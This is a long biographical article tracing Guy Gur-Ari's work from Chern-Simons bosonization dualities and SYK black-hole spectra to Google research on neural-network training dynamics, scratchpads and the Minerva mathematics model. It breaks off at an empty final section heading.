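# Guy Gur-Ari: from theoretical physics to Google research and Augment Code

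## Theoretical physics at Weizmann and Stanford, 2011 to 2018

Guy Gur-Ari is a theoretical physicist who moved into machine learning and in 2022 co-founded Augment Code, a company that makes AI tools for programmers. He holds a Ph.D. in theoretical physics from the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot, Israel, according to Augment, and his papers from 2011 and 2012 give Weizmann as his address. By November 2016 he was at Stanford University, where he worked as a postdoc. He listed both Stanford and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton as affiliations in June 2018, and only the Institute in December 2018. From 2019 he led a Google team that studied how neural networks learn. In October 2026 the software company Harness bought selected assets from Augment.

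### Bosons, fermions and the large N limit

Physicists sort particles into bosons and fermions. Any number of bosons can occupy the same quantum state, as the photons in a laser beam do, but two fermions cannot. This rule, the Pauli exclusion principle, spreads an atom's electrons across separate shells. The difference between bosons and fermions is absolute in three-dimensional space but less strict in two-dimensional space, where some force fields can change what happens when two particles swap places.

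Those force fields come from gauge theories. In a gauge theory each matter particle carries an internal label, and the physics stays the same if one redefines the labels separately at every point of space and time. That freedom requires a gauge field, which relates the labels at neighbouring points and transmits the force between particles. Electromagnetism is the simplest example. In the theory of the strong nuclear force the label ("colour") takes three values, and the equations are so hard that physicists often study a version with N colours and let N grow without bound, which is called the large N limit. Most contributions to a prediction then shrink to zero as powers of 1/N, and the rest can sometimes be added up exactly.

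### A duality between fermions and bosons

Gur-Ari's Weizmann papers concern the Chern-Simons field, a gauge field in two space dimensions plus time. It has no waves or particles of its own and acts only through its effect on matter. A whole number k, called the level, sets its strength, and a larger k means a weaker force.

The motive came from quantum gravity. Holographic duality is an exact match between a theory of gravity in a curved space and a theory without gravity on the boundary of that space. Nobody knew how to derive it, partly because one side or the other is usually too strongly interacting to calculate with. One conjectured example that avoids this problem pairs a gravity theory due to Mikhail Vasiliev with N free scalars, the simplest kind of boson. In *d=3 Bosonic Vector Models Coupled to Chern-Simons Gauge Theories* (2011), Aharony, Gur-Ari and Yacoby gently deformed this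 example by coupling the scalars to a Chern-Simons field.

They found that at infinite N the deformed theory still looks the same at every length scale (it is "conformal") for any coupling strength. It also has the same basic operators as the free theory, including an infinite tower of conserved currents. Such a tower normally means that the particles do not interact, so the three physicists checked whether the Chern-Simons force had any effect. They computed a correlation function, which measures how quantities at different points vary together, and showed that it depends on the coupling.

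The coupling is λ = N/k. (The 2011 paper defines it with an extra factor of 4π, which the later papers drop.) Each exchange of the gauge field between matter particles contributes a factor of 1/k, and each free sum over colours contributes a factor of N. If N and k grow together with their ratio fixed, infinitely many leading processes therefore contribute as powers of λ, and the theory remains interacting.

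Two simplifications make the sum possible. Loops of matter particles contribute little at large N, because the matter has only N components while the gauge field has N². And in a choice of variables called light-cone gauge, the Chern-Simons field doesn't interact with itself. The gauge field then travels without corrections, and the remaining diagrams consist of matter lines with a regular pattern of exchanges between them. Because the pattern is regular, the diagrams add up to a self-consistency equation, in which the full sum appears on both sides. Physicists can solve this equation for every λ instead of expanding in small λ.

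Aharony, Gur-Ari and Yacoby (2012), in *Correlation Functions of Large N Chern-Simons-Matter Theories and Bosonization in Three Dimensions*, carried this out for the scalars. One result gives the effective number of degrees of freedom:

Ñ = 2N sin(πλ)/(πλ).

At λ = 0, Ñ is 2N, the expected value for N complex scalars. As λ approaches 1, Ñ approaches 2(k − N), the value for k − N free complex fermions. Juan Maldacena and Alexander Zhiboedov had already shown, from symmetry alone, that the correlation functions of the boson theory must become those of a fermion theory at infinite coupling. The new calculation gave the number of fermions and the level of the matching fermion theory.

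For this match to hold, the bosons must also repel one another, with the repulsion tuned so that the theory stays conformal. Physicists call the result the critical boson theory. The two theories could not be equal without the repulsion, which raises the scaling dimension of the simplest scalar operator in the boson theory from 1 to 2, the same as in the fermion theory.

For example, fermions with N = 30 and k = 100 have λ = 0.3. At leading order in large N, the two couplings have opposite signs and their sizes add up to 1, so the dual bosons have λ = −0.7. The ratio N/|λ| is the same on both sides, here 30/0.3 = 100, so the bosons have rank 0.7 × 100 = 70.

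| | Fermions | Critical bosons |
|---|---|---|
| Rank N | 30 | 70 |
| Level k | 100 | −100 |
| Coupling λ = N/k | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Level in the other convention, k_YM | 70 | −30 |
| Effective degrees of freedom Ñ | 51.5 | 51.5 |

The fourth row matters because physicists define the level in two ways. The calculations in the papers mostly use the "renormalized" level k, whose size is |k_YM| + N, where k_YM is the level one gets by starting from a more conventional gauge theory at high energy. The duality is easier to see in terms of k_YM, because 30 and 70 swap, apart from a sign. Chern-Simons theories without matter also have this property, called level-rank duality, which physicists had known about for decades.

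By July 2012, the correlation functions agreed with the general predictions in every case that Aharony and colleagues had checked, and level-rank duality accounted for the pure gauge part. A companion paper by Gur-Ari and Yacoby, *Correlators of Large N Fermionic Chern-Simons Vector Models* (2012), covered the fermion side. The evidence for the duality was still limited, because a weakly coupled theory on one side always has a strongly coupled partner on the other, and nobody could calculate exactly at finite N.

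For finite N, the authors had only one test, which they called weak. Giving the fermions a mass removes them at low energy and leaves a pure Chern-Simons theory whose level depends on the sign of the mass. On the boson side, one sign leaves all N colours in place, while the other makes a scalar condense and reduces N by one. The remaining theories match for both signs, provided the fermion level shifts by one half (from 70 to 69.5 in the example). At David Kutasov's suggestion, the authors also raised the possibility of deriving the duality from a better-established one between supersymmetric theories. *Three Dimensional Bosonization From Supersymmetry* (2015) later took up this approach.

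### The thermal free energy

Earlier calculations of the free energy also contradicted the duality. The free energy of a hot system is, loosely, another count of its degrees of freedom, so two equivalent theories must have the same free energy at every temperature. But the results for the fermions and the scalars disagreed. The scalar result looked wrong even on its own, because its magnitude did not fall to zero as λ approached 1, where the effective number of degrees of freedom goes to zero.

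Simone Giombi, a co-author of the earlier fermion calculation, and Maldacena joined the three Weizmann physicists to resolve this. In *The Thermal Free Energy in Large N Chern-Simons-Matter Theories*, Aharony, Giombi and colleagues (2012) traced the problem to an assumption about the gauge field. To describe a system at temperature T, physicists treat time as a circle of circumference 1/T. A charged particle that goes once around this circle picks up a phase from the gauge field. With N colours there are N such phases, each an angle, given by the eigenvalues of a matrix called the holonomy. The earlier calculations set all N angles to zero, on the grounds that the matter pulls them together at high temperature, which is correct in many gauge theories.

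In a Chern-Simons theory the angles cannot all coincide. Aharony and colleagues explained this by also rolling up one of the space directions into a circle. The holonomies around the two circles are then related as position and momentum are in quantum mechanics, and the N eigenvalues behave like N fermions on a doughnut-shaped surface in a magnetic field. That surface has exactly |k| lowest-energy states, spaced 2π/|k| apart, and the exclusion principle allows at most one eigenvalue in each. The tightest packing around zero is therefore a uniform band of width 2πN/|k| = 2π|λ|. In the example, the band covers 30 per cent of the circle for the 30 fermions and 70 per cent for the 70 dual bosons.

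Gur-Ari and his coauthors found it strange that an argument about a small rolled-up direction should affect the free energy of a large system, and they gave a separate derivation in which the same effect appears as a ground-state energy proportional to the volume. The correction begins at order λ². They repeated the earlier calculations with the band included and found that the free energies of the fermions and the critical bosons match for every λ. Both now vanish as λ approaches 1, and close to that point the fermion result reduces to the known free energy of k − N critical bosons.

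This was better evidence than the correlation functions. Symmetry alone dictates the two-point and three-point functions, so in principle two different theories could share them. As far as the authors knew, that symmetry does not determine the free energy. In *Thermal Correlators and Bosonization Dualities in Large N Chern Simons Matter Theories*, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2019) added further tests at finite temperature by computing two-point functions of the simplest operators.

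The duality was still a conjecture in late 2025, though a well-supported one. Aharony, Frumkin and Mehl (2025), in *Large N Chern-Simons-matter fixed points with multiple flavors*, describe the fermion and scalar theories as "believed to be dual", and *A new web of dualities from Majorana Fermions* (2025) builds new dualities on a conjectured relation of the same family. *Chern-Simons-matter conformal field theory on fuzzy sphere* (2025) gives clear numerical evidence, from small systems, of conformal symmetry at a phase transition described by four supposedly dual theories. This fits the conjecture but does not prove that the four theories are equivalent.

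### Black holes and random matrices

At Stanford, Gur-Ari began studying the energy levels of black holes. A quantum black hole has finite entropy, so it should have discrete energy levels, like an atom, but standard calculations in gravity produce a continuous range of energies. That would make the black hole's response to a small disturbance keep decaying toward zero, erasing any trace of what fell in. If the levels are discrete, the response instead becomes tiny and continues to fluctuate at very late times. Physicists did not know how to explain the discreteness in terms of gravity.

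Cotler, Gur-Ari and seven colleagues studied the problem in *Black Holes and Random Matrices* (2016) using the Sachdev-Ye-Kitaev (SYK) model. The model consists of N Majorana fermions (fermions that are their own antiparticles) with no space to move in. Every group of four interacts, with a strength drawn at random from a bell curve. Physicists can solve the model at large N, and at strong coupling it is as chaotic as quantum mechanics allows, which is also true of black holes. At finite N it has 2^(N/2) states, or 131,072 for N = 34, which is few enough for a computer to find every energy level.

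The main tool was the spectral form factor. Each energy level is like a clock hand that turns at a speed proportional to its energy. The form factor adds up all the hands at time t, with less weight for high energies, and squares the length of the sum. In symbols, it is g(t) = ⟨|Z(β,t)|²⟩/⟨Z(β)⟩². Here Z(β,t) is the sum of exp(−βE − iEt) over the levels E, β is the inverse temperature, and the angle brackets mean an average over many random choices of the couplings.

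On a plot with logarithmic axes the curve has four features:

- The *slope* is a steep initial fall. The hands start out aligned and get out of step, at a rate that depends on the overall shape of the spectrum.
- The *dip* is the minimum.
- The *ramp* is a long rise, close to linear in time.
- The *plateau* is a constant value, which the N = 34 model reaches at a time of about 30,000 in units of the inverse coupling strength.

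The plateau shows that the levels are discrete. By then the hands point in effectively random directions, and their sum has the typical size of a random sum. The ramp lies below the plateau, so the hands must cancel better than random ones would, which requires the levels to be more evenly spaced than random numbers. The eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries are spaced this way because they repel each other, even when they are far apart in the spectrum. This long-range repulsion produces a linear rise. For the simplest class of random matrices of size L, the form factor (after subtracting the part responsible for the slope) grows as t/(2πL²) until t = 2L and is flat afterwards.

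A rise on a plot could have other causes, so Cotler and colleagues used a more specific check. Random matrices come in three standard classes, and the symmetries of the SYK model determine its class based on the remainder when N is divided by 8. The ramp should meet the plateau at a sharp corner in one class, smoothly in another and with a kink in the third. The computed curves followed this pattern, which is hard to explain without random matrix behaviour. For instance, the kinks appeared at N = 20 and N = 28, as predicted.

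It is less certain that the SYK results apply to real black holes. Gur-Ari and his coauthors conjectured that large black holes in general have a ramp and a plateau. But the SYK curves are smooth only because they are averaged over random couplings, while an ordinary theory has a single fixed set of couplings, which gives a highly erratic curve. They argued that averaging over short stretches of time would recover the ramp. *Fuzzy Spheres in Stringy Matrix Models* (2024) cautions that the puzzles that come with the random average may be peculiar to models like SYK and not apply to black holes in general.

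In the same month, Gur-Ari and Ethan Dyer, also at Stanford, studied the same question in theories without random couplings. *2D CFT Partition Functions at Late Times* (Dyer and Gur-Ari, 2016) covers conformal theories in one space dimension plus time, which are dual to gravity in three dimensions. Symmetry organizes the states of such a theory into families. Dyer and Gur-Ari showed that each family's contribution decays with time, and that no finite number of families can restore the missing information in a chaotic theory. In certain exactly solvable theories, they showed that an infinite sum of contributions does restore it. They also estimated that the dip comes at a time exponentially large in the number of degrees of freedom, and that a long period of growth follows. The paper began a long collaboration that soon extended to machine learning.

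### Leaving physics

Gur-Ari also worked on the SYK model at the Institute for Advanced Study. Many disordered systems freeze at low temperature into a "spin glass", stuck in one of many unrelated arrangements. If the SYK model did this, the black hole picture of it would fail. Gur-Ari, Mahajan and Vaezi (2018) argued in *Does the SYK model have a spin glass phase?* that it does not. An approximate calculation predicts a transition, but at a temperature so low that the approximation no longer holds, and the instability disappears in the theory that applies there. They did not consider this conclusive, so for support they used a cluster of graphics processors to compute the lowest energy levels of models with up to 46 fermions, and found that even the lowest levels follow random matrix statistics.

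By the end of 2018 he was publishing on neural networks. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that training soon proceeds mostly along a few of the very many possible directions. The paper still listed Gur-Ari's affiliation as the School of Natural Sciences in Princeton.

He explained the change on a software podcast, in the Modern CTO episode *Revolutionizing AI as a Physicist with Guy Gur-Ari, Co-Founder at Augment*. At Stanford he heard a lot of talk about machine learning and began to study it with a group of friends. He already knew how to program, which helped, though he describes his early research ideas in the field as "very bad". Image recognition impressed him. He had read about neural networks in high school and could not imagine one ever telling a cat from a dog, but now they did it routinely. Over the same period he lost interest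 in a career in string theory, the branch of physics he had trained in. He guessed that the theory is hundreds of years ahead of experiment. Physicists can produce beautiful and self-consistent theories, he said, but the energies needed to test them are out of reach and will remain so for a long time.

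## A Google team of physicists studies how neural networks learn, 2019 to 2020

Gur-Ari's mistake about cats and dogs changed what he expected from machine learning. He reasoned on the Modern CTO podcast that if the technology could overtake his predictions so completely within his lifetime, it was probably near the start of exponential growth. He came to see the field as a once-in-a-lifetime scientific revolution and wanted to work on it full-time.

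Gur-Ari and a few colleagues from physics pitched Google a team devoted to "opening the black box of machine learning models". Physicists, engineers and computer scientists would do basic research together on how the models work, using methods from theoretical physics to make the calculations easier. Google agreed. Gur-Ari led the team, which grew from three people to about ten and usually had two or three projects running at a time. In January 2025, on AI Native Dev's *RAG beats Fine-Tuning in learning your code base*, he said he had joined Google six years earlier, when people were mostly talking about image recognition. The team spent about two years on vision models and the training process, then switched to language models because of GPT-3.

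### What happens in training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It passes an input, such as an image, through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and usually applies a non-linear function to it. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The number of units in a layer is its width, n.

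The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Gradient descent repeatedly moves all the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient.

The number η is the learning rate. Most people estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes less computation but adds noise. This version is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

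Training can diverge if the learning rate is too large. Suppose the loss is a parabola, hx²/2, in a single parameter x, where h is the curvature. The gradient is hx, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηh. If ηh is between 1 and 2, x jumps across the minimum but lands closer to it than before. If ηh is above 2, x lands farther away every time and training diverges. So gradient descent is stable only where the curvature is below 2/η.

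### The tiny subspace

The loss of a real network has a different curvature in each direction. The Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, describes these curvatures. Its eigenvectors are directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of them. Levent Sagun and his collaborators had already noticed that when a network learns to sort inputs into k classes, about k eigenvalues become much larger than the rest. In the 2018 paper Gur-Ari wrote while still in Princeton, he and his colleagues called the space spanned by the eigenvectors of these k eigenvalues the top subspace, and everything else the bulk. They then measured the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies in the top subspace.

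One of their networks had two hidden layers of 100 units and roughly 90,000 parameters, and was trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in ten classes. The fraction of the gradient in the top subspace started small but soon came close to 1, so almost the entire gradient lay along ten directions out of 90,000. The same happened in two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After about 100 steps, the top subspace changed little, while the space spanned by the next ten eigenvectors kept rotating.

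Several checks linked the number of large eigenvalues to the task. The researchers found only two when they labelled the digits as odd or even, although the images still showed all ten digits. Shuffling the labels at random again gave ten large eigenvalues.

Gur-Ari and his coauthors also gave a simple argument that *learning* happens in this subspace. For a small enough step, the loss falls by η times the squared length of the gradient. If nearly all of that length is in the top subspace, an update that keeps only the part of the gradient in that subspace should reduce the loss nearly as much. They did not train a network this way, and they warned that doing so might alter the Hessian or make the top subspace start moving again.

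In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) trained networks normally until about 95 per cent of the gradient's length lay in the top subspace, then projected every later update onto it. The loss stopped falling and, in the long run, rose slowly. When they instead removed the top part of each update, which was most of it, training went on as well as before. The networks still had plenty to learn when the updates were changed. The convolutional network, for example, had reached only about 53 per cent accuracy on its training data.

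The likely explanation is that the loss is shaped like a narrow valley with a gently sloping floor. Song and colleagues illustrate this with the loss (1000x² + y²)/2, which is steep in x and shallow in y. At x = 0.01, y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), which points almost entirely across the valley even though most of the remaining loss comes from y. The noise in SGD repeatedly pushes the parameters a little way up the steep walls, and the gradient steps that bring them back down only undo the noise. Lasting progress comes from movement along the floor.

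A direct test by Song and colleagues supports this account. When they switched from SGD to the exact gradient over all the training data, the alignment with the top subspace quickly disappeared, and it came back when they restored the noise. The two methods followed almost the same path through parameter space.

So the 2018 measurements are sound, but the conclusion in the paper's title is not. The top directions still matter for stability. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), networks trained without them from the start often matched or beat SGD, but frequently diverged at larger learning rates. *BSFA* (2025) similarly reports that changing the size of the top part of the update mainly affects stability, while changing the size of the bulk part mainly affects training speed.

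### Feynman diagrams for wide networks

By September 2019 Gur-Ari and Dyer were both at Google, working on a problem much closer to their old one. Training becomes far simpler when the network's width n goes to infinity, just as some gauge theories become simpler when the number of colours goes to infinity. Training in this limit depends on the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs x and x′, the kernel is the sum, over all parameters, of the derivative of the output f(x) times the derivative of f(x′) with respect to the same parameter. It measures how strongly a training step on x′ changes the output for x. At infinite width the kernel keeps its initial value throughout training, so one can write down the outputs at any later time.

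Real networks have finite width, so their kernels change during training. Dyer and Gur-Ari studied how fast these changes shrink as networks get wider in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams* (2019). They adapted the diagrams that Gerard 't Hooft had used for gauge theories at large N.

The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer, no non-linearity and a single number x as its input:

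f(x) = n^(−1/2) × (V₁U₁ + … + VₙUₙ) x.

The weights U and V start as independent random numbers with mean zero. One wants the average, over all random starts, of a product of outputs or their derivatives. Because the mean is zero, a term contributes only if its weights pair up, and the diagrams keep track of the pairings:

1. Draw a point for every factor in the product.
2. Give each point one U line and one V line, and connect them to other points in every possible way. If two factors share a derivative, their points must share a line.
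3. Count n^(−1/2) for each point and n for each closed loop. The diagram with the highest power of n sets the bound.

The product f(x)f(x′) has two points in one loop, which gives n^(−1/2) × n^(−1/2) × n = 1, so the typical size of the output doesn't depend on the width.

The rate at which the kernel changes during training involves a product of four factors: a second derivative of the output, two first derivatives, and the output itself. Shared derivatives connect the first three. U and V lines alternate around a loop, so every loop has an even number of points, and the fourth point must join the other three. The result is one loop through four points, which gives n × n^(−2) = 1/n, so doubling the width n halves the bound on the kernel's change.

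For general networks there is a shortcut that needs no drawing. Group factors that share derivatives into clusters. If there are m factors, and nₑ clusters have an even number of members and nₒ an odd number, the average grows no faster than n to the power

s = nₑ + nₒ/2 − m/2.

The kernel's rate of change has one cluster of size three and one of size one, so s = 0 + 1 − 2 = −1, as before.

Dyer and Gur-Ari proved this formula for networks of any depth without non-linearities, for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer when all the inputs are equal, and for networks with smooth non-linearities and a single hidden layer. It is a conjecture for deep non-linear networks in general, the kind used in practice, but the numerical support is good. They computed six averages in networks with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192, using 1,000 random starts at each width. For one average,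 the formula gives a power of −1, and the fitted powers were −0.98 without a non-linearity, −1.03 with ReLU and −1.01 with the smooth function tanh. Another average shrank as n^(−2) in two of the three network types, which is consistent with the formula because n^(−1) is only an upper bound.

The 1/n result for the kernel improved on an earlier bound of n^(−1/2) and matched the measured changes. It rests on the additional assumption that the kernel can be expanded as a power series in training time and the large-width limit taken term by term. The diagrams give only the power of n, not the coefficient, although the paper separately derives explicit formulas for the first correction. *Asymptotics of Wide Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) extended the method to convolutional networks.

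### The catapult mechanism

These expansions work only for small learning rates. In a very wide network, the kernel's largest eigenvalue λ plays the role of the curvature, so in the infinite-width theory, training diverges once the learning rate η exceeds 2/λ. But practitioners often train finite networks at higher rates, and often get their best results there. In *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) used a solvable model to explain how this is possible.

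The model is the linear network from above with one training example, whose input is 1 and whose target is 0. If u and v are the two lists of weights, the output is f = u·v/√n, the loss is f²/2, and the kernel is the single number λ = (|u|² + |v|²)/n. A gradient step subtracts ηfv/√n from u and ηfu/√n from v. Putting the new weights into the definitions of f and λ gives

f′ = f(1 − ηλ + η²f²/n)

λ′ = λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4).

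These equations are exact. At infinite width the terms with 1/n drop out, λ stays fixed, and each step multiplies f by 1 − ηλ, as for the parabola. At finite width those terms start out small, but they grow with f². If η is between 2/λ and 4/λ, the output grows at first. Since ηλ − 4 is negative, the growing output then lowers λ, and training converges once λ is low enough for the learning rate.

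For example, take n = 100, η = 3 and starting values f = 1 and λ = 1. (Random initial weights would give λ close to 2, but 1 keeps the arithmetic simple.)

| Step | Output f | Kernel λ | ηλ | Loss f²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1.91 | 0.97 | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 3.02 | 0.85 | 2.55 | 4.56 |
| 3 | −2.21 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 2.44 |
| 4 | −0.17 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

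The loss rises ninefold before it collapses. Meanwhile, λ falls past 2/η, which is 0.67 here, and ends far below it. The output f begins to shrink at step 3, even though ηλ is still above 2 at the start of that step, because the term η²f²/n is by then large enough to help reduce f. This term shrinks as f gets small, so the loss can reach zero only if λ ends up below 2/η.

When η is above 4/λ, ηλ − 4 is positive, and a growing output increases λ instead. With η = 5 and the same starting values, λ rises from 1 to 1.05, then 1.93, then 4.07, and the loss is above 170 after three steps. Lewkowycz and colleagues call the three ranges the lazy phase (η below 2/λ), the catapult phase and the divergent phase. The ranges are defined by the value of λ at the start of training.

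The catapult occurs at any width if training lasts for a number of steps proportional to log n. The important terms carry a factor 1/n, but the output grows exponentially and only has to reach about √n for them to matter. At η = 3 the output roughly doubles at each step, so a network 100 times as wide needs only three or four more steps. No finite number of 1/n corrections, of the kind the diagram method supplies, can describe the catapult, because all of them are equally large once the output reaches that size. Lewkowycz and colleagues compare the change at 2/λ to a phase transition, such as the boiling of water.

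### Tests on real networks

The team had derived the thresholds from a linear network with one training example, which is much simpler than the networks used in practice, so they tested them as predictions on more realistic networks. These included a ReLU network with three hidden layers, trained on MNIST, and a Wide ResNet, a much larger image network, trained on CIFAR-10. When the learning rate η was below 2/λ, the kernel's largest eigenvalue stayed roughly constant early in training. At learning rates above 2/λ, the eigenvalue dropped below 2/η while the loss spiked, usually for fewer than ten steps.

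The model's upper threshold matched the experiments less well. Tanh networks failed to train at learning rates above about 4/λ, as in the model, but ReLU networks kept training up to about 12/λ. The paper suggests that ReLU may provide a second way of reducing curvature, but does not settle the question.

It is harder to say whether the catapult makes networks better. It leads to flatter minima, where the loss has low curvature, and earlier studies had linked these to better accuracy on new data. With a fixed number of steps, the best accuracy was always in the catapult phase. But that comparison favours large learning rates, because a network with a small one has not moved far by the end. The team therefore also compared networks with the same product of learning rate η and number of steps. The Wide ResNet still did best above 2/λ when the researchers lowered the learning rate at the end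 of training. For a smaller convolutional network, accuracy stayed level all the way up to the maximum learning rate and did not correlate with curvature.

All these experiments used the squared-error loss, and the main ones used no momentum, a common addition to SGD that carries over part of the previous step. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) soon found a catapult with classification losses, though its theory covers only linear networks.

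### The edge of stability

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that networks also approach the limit 2/η from below. When they trained with the exact gradient and a fixed learning rate, the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, rose to about 2/η and then hovered there. The loss fluctuated from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. They named this the edge of stability. The catapult starts with the sharpness above 2/η, but the edge of stability can follow it. According to *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (Litman, 2026), a large learning rate first drives the sharpness down, and the sharpness later climbs back to 2/η.

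The process that holds the sharpness there resembles the catapult, because in both cases overshooting lowers the curvature that caused it. At the edge, the parameters bounce back and forth along the sharpest direction. Alex Damian and colleagues worked out in 2023 how higher-order terms in the loss turn this bouncing into a slow drift toward lower sharpness, and *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) describes this mechanism.

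This explains why training stays near the edge but not why it gets there. Litman addresses that by adding up the decreases in loss over training. In each step, the loss falls by the squared length of the step times half the gap between 2/η and the average curvature along that step. The total decrease is limited, so if the network keeps moving enough that the squared step lengths add up to infinity, the gap must average out to zero.

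The threshold is less exact in practice than the name suggests. Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, trained a small network with 13 optimizers and compared the observed sharpness with the predicted limit. For plain gradient descent, the ratio ranged from 0.90 to 1.62 and increased with the learning rate. For AdaGrad, it reached 21. They attribute this to the usual formula, which considers the steepest direction, while actual updates point only partly that way. When they measured the curvature along the updates, the typical values stayed at or below about 1.

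Catapults have since also become a way to test whether instability limits the sharpness, which a plateau alone does not prove. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) proposes restarting training from a saved point with slightly less stable settings, such as a different learning rate or batch size. If the network was at the edge of stability, the loss should spike and then usually settle at a new level.

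Sharpness does not rise to the edge of stability in every network. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that it rises only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilize and the effective learning rate leaves room for it to increase.

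## Language models and mathematical reasoning at Google, 2020 to 2022

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text, called a token, which may be a word, part of a word or a single digit. It can write whole answers by repeating this prediction. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, did this well enough that people could give it tasks in ordinary English.

Gur-Ari gave two reasons on Modern CTO for calling GPT-3 pivotal, one of which was speed. To test an earlier model on a new task, researchers usually had to collect a dataset and fine-tune the model (train it further) on that task, which took hours at best and sometimes months. GPT-3 could often pick up a task without retraining from a few solved examples in its input, a method called few-shot prompting, so an experiment took minutes.

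The other reason was that language allows richer experiments. His team had tried to study reasoning with image models, using simple games, but they could learn only a limited amount from a model that sorts pictures into categories. With a language model, the question and the answer are both text, so researchers can pose almost any problem and read the reply.

The team's first project with language models was BIG-bench, a collection of tests. Models were solving the existing benchmarks almost as fast as people could write them, so the organizers asked other researchers to contribute harder tasks. More than 400 people contributed over 200 tasks, and *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2022) reported the results. Larger models did better, but even the largest did poorly compared with people. Scores usually rose smoothly with model size on tasks that depend on knowledge or memory. Sudden jumps were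 more common on tasks that took several steps or gave credit only for a fully correct answer.

### Scratchpads

Problems with several steps are hard for a transformer, the type of network behind these models, because it has a fixed number of layers. If it must answer immediately, it can't use more computation on a hard sum than on an easy one. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) got around this by letting the model first write out intermediate steps in a "scratchpad". The paper lists Gur-Ari third among its twelve authors and gives his affiliation as Google's Blueshift team.

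They taught models to add 29 and 57 by writing out the method children learn at school:

| Digits still to add | Result so far | Carry |
|---|---|---|
| 2 9 + 5 7 | | 0 |
| 2 + 5 | 6 | 1 |
| none | 8 6 | 0 |

Each line requires only one small sum. The model can also read earlier lines, so it doesn't have to hold the whole calculation in its internal state.

Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to a billion parameters on 100,000 sums with numbers of one to eight digits. The models with a scratchpad learned to add once they were large enough, while those without one failed at every size. On numbers of nine and ten digits, which were not in the training data, the models with a scratchpad improved steadily with size and those without one failed completely.

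The gain could have come from the extra information in the training examples, so the researchers trained some models with scratchpads and then retrained them to answer directly. These models did no better than models trained without scratchpads. A model seems to benefit only if it writes down the steps when it answers.

Scratchpads helped less on harder tasks. When a model with 137 billion parameters evaluated polynomials after seeing four examples, a scratchpad raised its accuracy from 8.8 to 20.1 per cent. Nye and colleagues also asked models to predict the output of Python programs by listing every line executed and the value of every variable. With only 374 training problems, this method solved 5 per cent of the test problems, while answering directly solved 10 per cent. The scratchpad method reached 27 per cent after training on much more data, including programs the model had written.

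A scratchpad also doesn't ensure that each of the model's intermediate results follows from the last. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that credits Nye and colleagues with the scratchpad idea, describes this as a remaining weakness.

### PaLM and Minerva

PaLM, Google's large general language model of 2022, had up to 540 billion parameters and was a predecessor of Gemini. Gur-Ari is one of its many authors. He told Modern CTO that he worked on part of the evaluation, which measures whether a change improves a model, and that he later did some work on PaLM 2.

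His part in Minerva was much larger. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) built Minerva by training PaLM further on mathematics and science. The paper lists Gur-Ari as one of four people who led and advised the project throughout. He also worked on the methods for choosing among answers and helped analyse the results and write the paper, while others prepared the data and trained the models.

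The new training data contained 38.5 billion tokens, drawn in nearly equal parts from scientific papers on the arXiv preprint server and web pages containing mathematics, plus a little general text. The usual ways of cleaning web pages can destroy formulas, so the team wrote software that removed most of the page code but kept the mathematical notation. The training text therefore included complete equations alongside the sentences that explained them.

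Minerva could not use a calculator or run code. For each question, the team showed it a few problems with worked solutions, and it then wrote a solution step by step. A program compared the final answer with the correct one, treating equivalent forms such as 1/√3 and √3/3 as equal.

The team got much better results by having the model solve the same problem many times and taking the most common final answer. A problem usually has few right answers and many possible wrong ones, so mistakes tend to be spread across different answers. If a model is right 30 per cent of the time and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10 per cent of the time, then in 64 attempts the right answer will appear about 19 times and each wrong one about six times or fewer. The right answer therefore usually wins, but this method can't help on problems where the model's most common answer is wrong.

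The table gives the results for the largest models, in per cent. MATH has 12,000 problems at middle and high school level, many of them from competitions. GSM8k has easier word problems, and MMLU-STEM has multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. OCWCourses has 272 undergraduate problems that the team collected from MIT courses.

| Test | PaLM, one answer | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, majority vote | Best earlier published result |
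|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8.8 | 33.6 | 50.3 | 6.9 |
| OCWCourses | 7.1 | 17.6 | 30.8 | none |
| GSM8k | 56.5 | 58.8 | 78.5 | 74.4 |
| MMLU-STEM | 58.7 | 63.9 | 75.0 | 54.9 |

The extra training helped most on the harder problems. On GSM8k it raised single-answer accuracy by only about two percentage points, and the earlier record of 74.4 per cent was PaLM's own score with majority voting.

Gur-Ari recalled on AI Native Dev that the models could "pass university entrance exams". The paper reports a score for one exam, the Polish national mathematics exam, which about 270,000 high school students take each year. The largest Minerva model scored 65 per cent. The mid-sized model, with 62 billion parameters, scored 57 per cent, the national average in 2021.

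### Memorisation and mistakes

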